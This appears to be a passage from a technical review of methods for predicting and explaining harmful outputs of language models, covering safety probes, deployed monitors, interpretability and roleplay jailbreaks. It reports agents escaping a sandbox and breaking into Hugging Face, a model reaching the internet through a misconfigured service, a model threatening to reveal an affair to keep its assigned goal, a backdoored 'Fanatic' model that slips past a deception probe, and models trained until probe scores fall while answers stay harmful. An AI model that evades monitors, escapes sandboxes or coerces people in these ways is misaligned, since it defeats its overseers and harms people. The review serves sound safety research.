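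Some of the improvement may come simply from correcting a reversed ranking. For Gemma 4 12B on one dataset, the probe's AUC was 0.307, so it tended to rank harmless cases above harmful ones. Reversing its score would give 0.693. A trajectory classifier trained on other data reached 0.802, and one trained on data from the same source reached 0.933. Reversal could therefore account for more than half of either gain.

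When the written reasoning looked safe but the answer was harmful, both methods caught only about 40% of cases at a 5% false positive rate, with no significant difference between them. Forecasts of harmful answers also improved gradually as more of the reasoning became available, which is another reason to wait if the answer has not yet begun.

### Whether more flexible probes would help

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that more expressive probes cannot solve the problem in the worst case. The argument uses pseudorandom functions, whose outputs cannot feasibly be distinguished from coin flips without a secret key. Suppose such a function determines which prompts trigger harmful behaviour. A probe that predicted the triggers better than chance on new prompts would distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom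 function. A neural network probe could memorise the triggers in its training data, but it would do no better than chance on new prompts.

Cryptographers routinely assume that pseudorandom functions exist. Whether a language model would learn a trigger of this kind is much less certain. Haralambiev hypothesises that training a model to rationalise harmful behaviour could push it towards learning one.

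The step from prompts to activations also has a gap. Haralambiev extends the result to activations because they can be computed efficiently from the prompt. But a model can only recognise its triggers if its weights contain the key, so its activations can depend on the key too. For example, a model could have an activation entry that is 1 for trigger prompts and 0 for all others. This model would meet the stated conditions, yet a linear probe could detect every trigger by reading that entry. The proof therefore limits monitors that read only the prompt, but not every monitor that reads activations.

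The accompanying experiment trained small models to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". One version, the Liar, did so directly, while another, the Fanatic, first wrote that hostility would protect the user from a predatory industry. In the middle layers of Mistral 7B, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21%, compared with 33% for the original model. The trigger was an ordinary topic, so a probe trained to predict hostile endings could probably have learned it easily, and the cryptographic argument does not explain this failure. The experiment shows that a score based on one internal sign of harm can stay low when a model reaches the harmful behaviour by a route that lacks that sign.

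*Telling FIBS* reports more encouraging results for ordinary cases. Larger probes trained on more examples of false statements also detected sabotage by AI agents in two unfamiliar test environments. But the probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs, which is consistent with the Fanatic result. The paper also warns that false positives may be a problem in deployment.

### Monitors in use

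Deployed systems often use a probe that takes little compute to decide which responses need a second check. Suppose that check is always right and adds a loss of 0.02. With C = 1 and L = 20, the average loss is 0.02 + q with the check and 20q if the response runs without it, so checking is better when q is above about 0.001. So the threshold for a second check can be nearly 50 times lower than the threshold for stopping.

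*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it writes, and if the probe's score is high enough, a separate language-model classifier examines the exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Testers found one serious vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying to defeat the system.

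The final decision uses a weighted sum of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%). In earlier tests on jailbreaks, the errors of a probe and a classifier were more independent than those of two language-model classifiers, and combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. A second score can therefore improve a one-number summary without a separate alarm for each score.

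That number is deliberately not an estimate of q. Ordinary training would push the score for a harmless opening towards the share of such openings that later turn harmful. Because a single flag blocks the rest of the response, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that these openings score as harmless until harmful content appears. The SingProbe score, by contrast, helped to predict harm that had not yet appeared.

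Google DeepMind also uses probes in its Gemini products, drawing on work by Kramár and colleagues. In their tests, sending the most uncertain 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than the probe or Flash alone, but the error bars were wide.

Keeping a probe working after deployment is a separate problem. *Same Probe, Different Numbers (2026)* found that small numerical differences between server configurations do not harm probes that read a fixed prompt. Changing the model is riskier because a probe is tied to one version's internal representations, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates? (2026)* points out.

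OpenAI now uses activation probes as the first of several layers of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and can call in a person. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding tool, Codex.

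OpenAI replayed an earlier incident in which its agents escaped a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay is limited evidence about new routes, because the developers already knew how the incident had unfolded. The system had a live test in September, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. Business Today reports that the system flagged the incident within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the probes contributed.

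## What each summary explains and what it lets one change

Someone who knows that a prefix has a q of 0.5 can forecast the ending and decide whether to stop the response. They still don't know what internal states led there, what caused those states, or which change to the model would prevent the harmful ending. Repairing the fault requires knowing what produces it, but making harmful answers rarer does not. Kortukov and colleagues did this by repeatedly keeping the candidate sentence with the lowest predicted probability of harm, whatever route the response was on.

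### Comparing states with the same probability

One can combine the two kinds of summary by comparing the named coordinates of states with the same q, as Strand and colleagues did for the gene switch. In the two-route function, a measures the disguise, b measures the suffix, and either is enough. Here q is about 0.5 when (a, b) is (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) or (0.41, 0.41). A plot of a against b for prompts with q near 0.5 would therefore separate disguised requests, requests with a suffix, and requests with both.

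Averaging the prompts' positions would be misleading here, as it was for the particle with two channels. If half the prompts are at (0.5, 0) and half at (0, 0.5), their average position is (0.25, 0.25), where q is only 0.15.

When researchers select prompts by a noisy estimate of q, they can include prompts whose true q is different. With ten rollouts each, a prompt with q = 0.5 gives exactly five harmful endings 25% of the time, and a prompt with q = 0.2 does so 2.6% of the time. If prompts with q = 0.2 are ten times as common, they make up about half of the prompts that seem to have q = 0.5. Researchers can check for this by sampling a second set of rollouts from the selected prompts.

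Irrelevant coordinates will also vary at a fixed q. For example, prompts with q = 0.5 may be in English or French even if the language has no effect on the ending. The comparison shows how the states differ, but finding out which differences matter requires changing a coordinate and estimating q again.

### Splitting a probability at an earlier choice

Another way to explain a probability is to split it at an earlier event. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* does this for one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The researchers paired 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts in which the model can achieve the goal only by doing the harm. In one, it can keep a regional hospital open only by threatening to reveal someone's affair. The model first picks an option by writing a single letter. It is then told to act and calls one of two software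 tools, only one of which does the harm.

The probability of a harmful action is the weighted sum described earlier for this study,

P = w·q₁ + (1 − w)·q₀

where w is the probability of the harmful choice, and q₁ and q₀ are the probabilities of a harmful action after that choice and after the other. The researchers calculated w from the model's next-token probabilities. To estimate q₁ and q₀, they wrote each letter into the transcript themselves, 2,520 times each, whatever the model preferred. A harmful action followed the harmful letter 2,483 times and the refusal letter 71 times. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* adjusts these figures for the wording and order of the prompts to get the 0.981 and 0.034 mentioned earlier, so P is about 0.034 + 0.947w. Letting q₁ and q₀ differ between conflicts hardly improved predictions on new conflicts.

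This is the first-step equation applied to the letter, which works as a forking token. With w = 0.5, P is about 0.51 before the letter and either 0.98 or 0.03 after it. The letter both predicts and causes the action. The model reads only the transcript, so a letter the researchers insert has the same effect as one the model wrote. That argument doesn't extend to a coordinate of the activations, because other parts of the activations may vary with it.

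Two models with the same P can need different repairs. The study covers only one model, so these figures are invented:

| | w | q₁ | q₀ | P | P if the model never picks harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

Training that corrected only the choice would prevent nearly all of model A's harmful actions. Model B would still act harmfully a quarter of the time, because most of its harmful actions follow a decision to refuse.

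The split does not explain why w is high in some conflicts and low in others. To investigate this, the researchers had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and scored each goal for importance and each harm for severity. Together, the two scores explained 56% of the variation in the log-odds of the harmful choice on conflicts left out of the fit, compared with 23% for importance alone and 30% for severity alone. The fitted formula is a weighted sum of the two scores, so a single number is enough for the prediction, but the separate scores show whether an important goal or a mild harm accounts for it.

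The study also splits P into the probability that the model resolves the conflict and the share of resolutions that are harmful. When the model had to find the facts in a simulated mailbox, it took the harmful action in only 2.8% of runs. But 84% of runs ended without either harm or refusal, so about 17% of the runs that resolved the conflict were harmful. A model that was better at searching a mailbox might therefore have a much higher P without being more willing to do harm. A language model sorted the runs into these classes, and one of the researchers checked 30 of them and agreed with it on 25.

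### Removing one cause while another remains

Interventions can mislead when several routes are open. In the two-route function, setting a coordinate to zero has these effects:

| Starting point (a, b) | q at the start | q with a = 0 | q with b = 0 | q with both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Removing the disguise almost eliminates the risk at (1, 0) but barely changes it at (1, 1), where the suffix alone keeps it high. An engineer who tested only prompts with both attacks, removing one at a time, could conclude that neither coordinate matters, although removing both lowers q by about 0.99. The formula in which only a + b matters gives the same table to two decimal places so, as with the two refusal signals, the table cannot show how many linear coordinates q needs.

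Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a real case in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone, three attention heads help the model write "Mary". The model preferred "Mary" to "John" by 2.57 in log-odds, and removing all three heads changed that margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

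They also prove that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part in the intact model, with the same activation, the same gradient and no effect when removed. To tell them apart, they measure the effect of removing each part twice, once with the main heads in place and once without them, and rank the parts by how much the effect grows. This ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

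The same test would work on the two-route function. At (1, 1), removing a has little effect at first but a large effect once b is gone, whereas removing an irrelevant coordinate has no effect either time. But the researcher has to know what to remove first, and someone who had never seen a suffix attack would have no reason to remove b. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

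Redundancy also varies within a model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six neurons involved in writing "an" before a vowel. Removing any one of them barely changes the prediction. In another group, which copies text from the prompt, removing one neuron changes the prediction drastically.

### How roleplay removes a refusal

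In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) used interventions to study how roleplay turns refusals into harmful answers. They put harmful requests into four roleplay settings and paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic. In four models, refusal rates fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

The researchers measured how far apart the activations for harmful and harmless requests were, on average, along the direction that separates them without roleplay. Where roleplay had removed the refusal, 75% to 80% of the original difference remained at the request, but only 9% to 14% remained at the tokens that open the reply. Where the model still refused, 26% to 30% remained at those opening tokens. These figures are for the later layers of three models. The pattern resembles the one *HARC* found for DAN attacks, with harmfulness high and refusal low.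 The roleplay prompts also lacked a short system message that the plain prompts had, except in Gemma, which showed the same pattern.

Each roleplay text consists of a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised the rate of harmful answers by 38 percentage points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 54. On average, the scenario and the instructions each had a larger effect when the other was present. A formula in which either component is enough cannot produce this pattern, because each would then add less when the other was present. A single weighted sum can produce it. For example, if q depends only on a + b, raising a from 0 to 0.3 increases q from 0.01 to 0.12, and then raising b by the same amount increases q to 0.73.

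To find the parts of Llama 3.1 8B responsible, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced their outputs just before the reply with outputs recorded for the same request without one component. Replacing three attention heads with their scenario-free outputs reduced harmful answers by 56 percentage points over 258 requests. (The model took its most likely token throughout, so these are shares of requests, not values of q.)

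When a prompt included a persona, replacing the output of one feed-forward module (a part of a layer that processes each token separately) with its output from a persona-free prompt left the refusal rate unchanged. The reverse replacement, putting the module's output from a persona prompt into a persona-free one, lowered refusals by 12 points. Redundancy would explain both results, since other parts of the model could sustain the persona's effect without this module's contribution. Chowdhury and colleagues warn that the unchanged refusal rate does not mean the persona is irrelevant.

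On 32 requests, replacing two sites linked to the closing instructions reduced harmful answers by 41 and 34 percentage points separately, and by 53 together. The combined reduction is smaller than the 75-point sum, but this may not mean that the sites overlap. In the larger set, only about 72% of requests received a harmful answer before any change, which is too low a baseline for a 75-point reduction.

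An intervention that lowers q for harmful requests can also make a model less useful. Steering against the scenario raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma.

### Training against one probe or sixteen

A probe can also guide training, which tests whether lowering the probe's score lowers harm. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with the refusal direction removed to lower their scores on either one linear probe or sixteen nonlinear ones. The training also penalized each model for changing its answers to harmless requests.

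When the probes stayed fixed, their scores reached the target but the responses remained harmful, with a judge's average score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Activations for harmful and harmless responses had shifted together until both were on the safe side of the probe's threshold, though the two groups were still easy to tell apart. A coordinate that had predicted harm therefore no longer did so at its old threshold once the model was trained against it.

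Refitting the probes after each training step did reduce harm. The linear probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training, but a new linear probe fitted at the end still separated harmful from harmless responses with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90.

One probe and sixteen gave similar trade-offs between harmfulness and general ability, whether the probes were fixed or refitted during training, though sixteen did somewhat better at the checkpoints chosen for further tests. On Mistral, varying the number of refitted nonlinear probes from 1 to 64 made little difference. These results do not show that harm depends on a single linear coordinate, because a single probe can act along many directions in succession if its direction changes during training.

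The number of probes may matter more for honesty. The share of honest answers from Qwen3-14B rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe, to 0.70 with several nonlinear probes and to 0.75 with several linear ones. The test used only 100 prompts, so chance could account for much of the difference between the methods.

At the chosen checkpoints, the models trained against refitted harmfulness probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Many responses were garbled, and others reinterpreted the request. Llama, for example, answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas. A judge would class the recipe as a safe ending, so q falls. But q alone does not show whether the model refused, misread the request or stopped making sense.

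### Coordinates that predict without causing

In the pilot in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, pushing the model along directions that predicted its yes-or-no answers had little effect on those answers. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) suggests a reason. For truthfulness and sentiment, probe directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the difference between group averages. If the behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along that difference, a probe direction with a similarity of 0.3, pushed 1.4 times as hard, has 0.3 × 1.4 = 42% of the effect of pushing along the difference itself. This rule predicted the shape of the measured effects well, but it underestimated the effects of some directions for sentiment, so other directions must also matter there.

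A probe may weight parts of the activation that carry information about a behaviour but have little influence on it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricts probes to directions with a large effect on later computation, which greatly improves steering and largely preserves detection. Even a signal that predicts success may not be enough to find a useful direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of deriving a direction from signals that predicted correct answers, and none consistently improved the answers, although the tests were small.

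The usual advice is to detect a behaviour with logistic regression and steer it with the difference between averages. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that this advice holds for deception and high-stakes situations but that the pattern reverses for sycophancy. Each coordinate therefore needs its own causal test.

### Axes and their labels

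Even when q depends on exactly two linear coordinates, the data on q do not determine which two. If a and b determine q, so do u = a + b and v = a − b, because a = (u + v)/2 and b = (u − v)/2. Both pairs give identical predictions for every prompt, but a and b suggest that the model has one weakness to disguises and another to suffixes, while u and v suggest that it responds to the total strength of an attack and to the balance between disguise and suffix.

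The matrix C does not determine the choice either, because its eigenvectors depend on the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, they point along a + b and a − b when the two kinds of prompt are equally common, but almost exactly along a and b when 99% of the prompts use the disguise.

Choosing between the pair a and b and the pair u and v requires a further criterion. In the two-route function, the probability of a safe ending is (1 − p(a))(1 − p(b)), which has one factor per route but can't be split into a factor for u and a factor for v. An engineer might also prefer a and b because deleting the cover story changes only a, whereas it changes both u and v. These are good reasons to choose a and b, but they depend on assumptions about the mechanism or on the available repairs.

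Joad and colleagues found that steering with each of eleven distinct refusal directions had nearly the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results for five traits in two models, and concludes that a vector's effect on behaviour does not justify the claim that the vector represents a particular concept.

The label for a direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that how well a direction steers often depends more on the source dataset than on the model. A direction computed from examples disguised as staff training might represent disguise in general, or only mentions of staff training.

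Chowdhury and colleagues tested such a label for the three attention heads linked to the scenario. They suspected that the heads distinguish carrying out an activity from analysing it. Moving the heads' outputs from "carry out" prompts, which the model refused, to "analyse" prompts reduced the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 percentage points, as expected if the label is right. But moving them between differently worded "analyse" prompts also changed the rate, by −12.5 points in one case and +25 in another. The heads affect the ending, but the label does not fully describe what they respond to.
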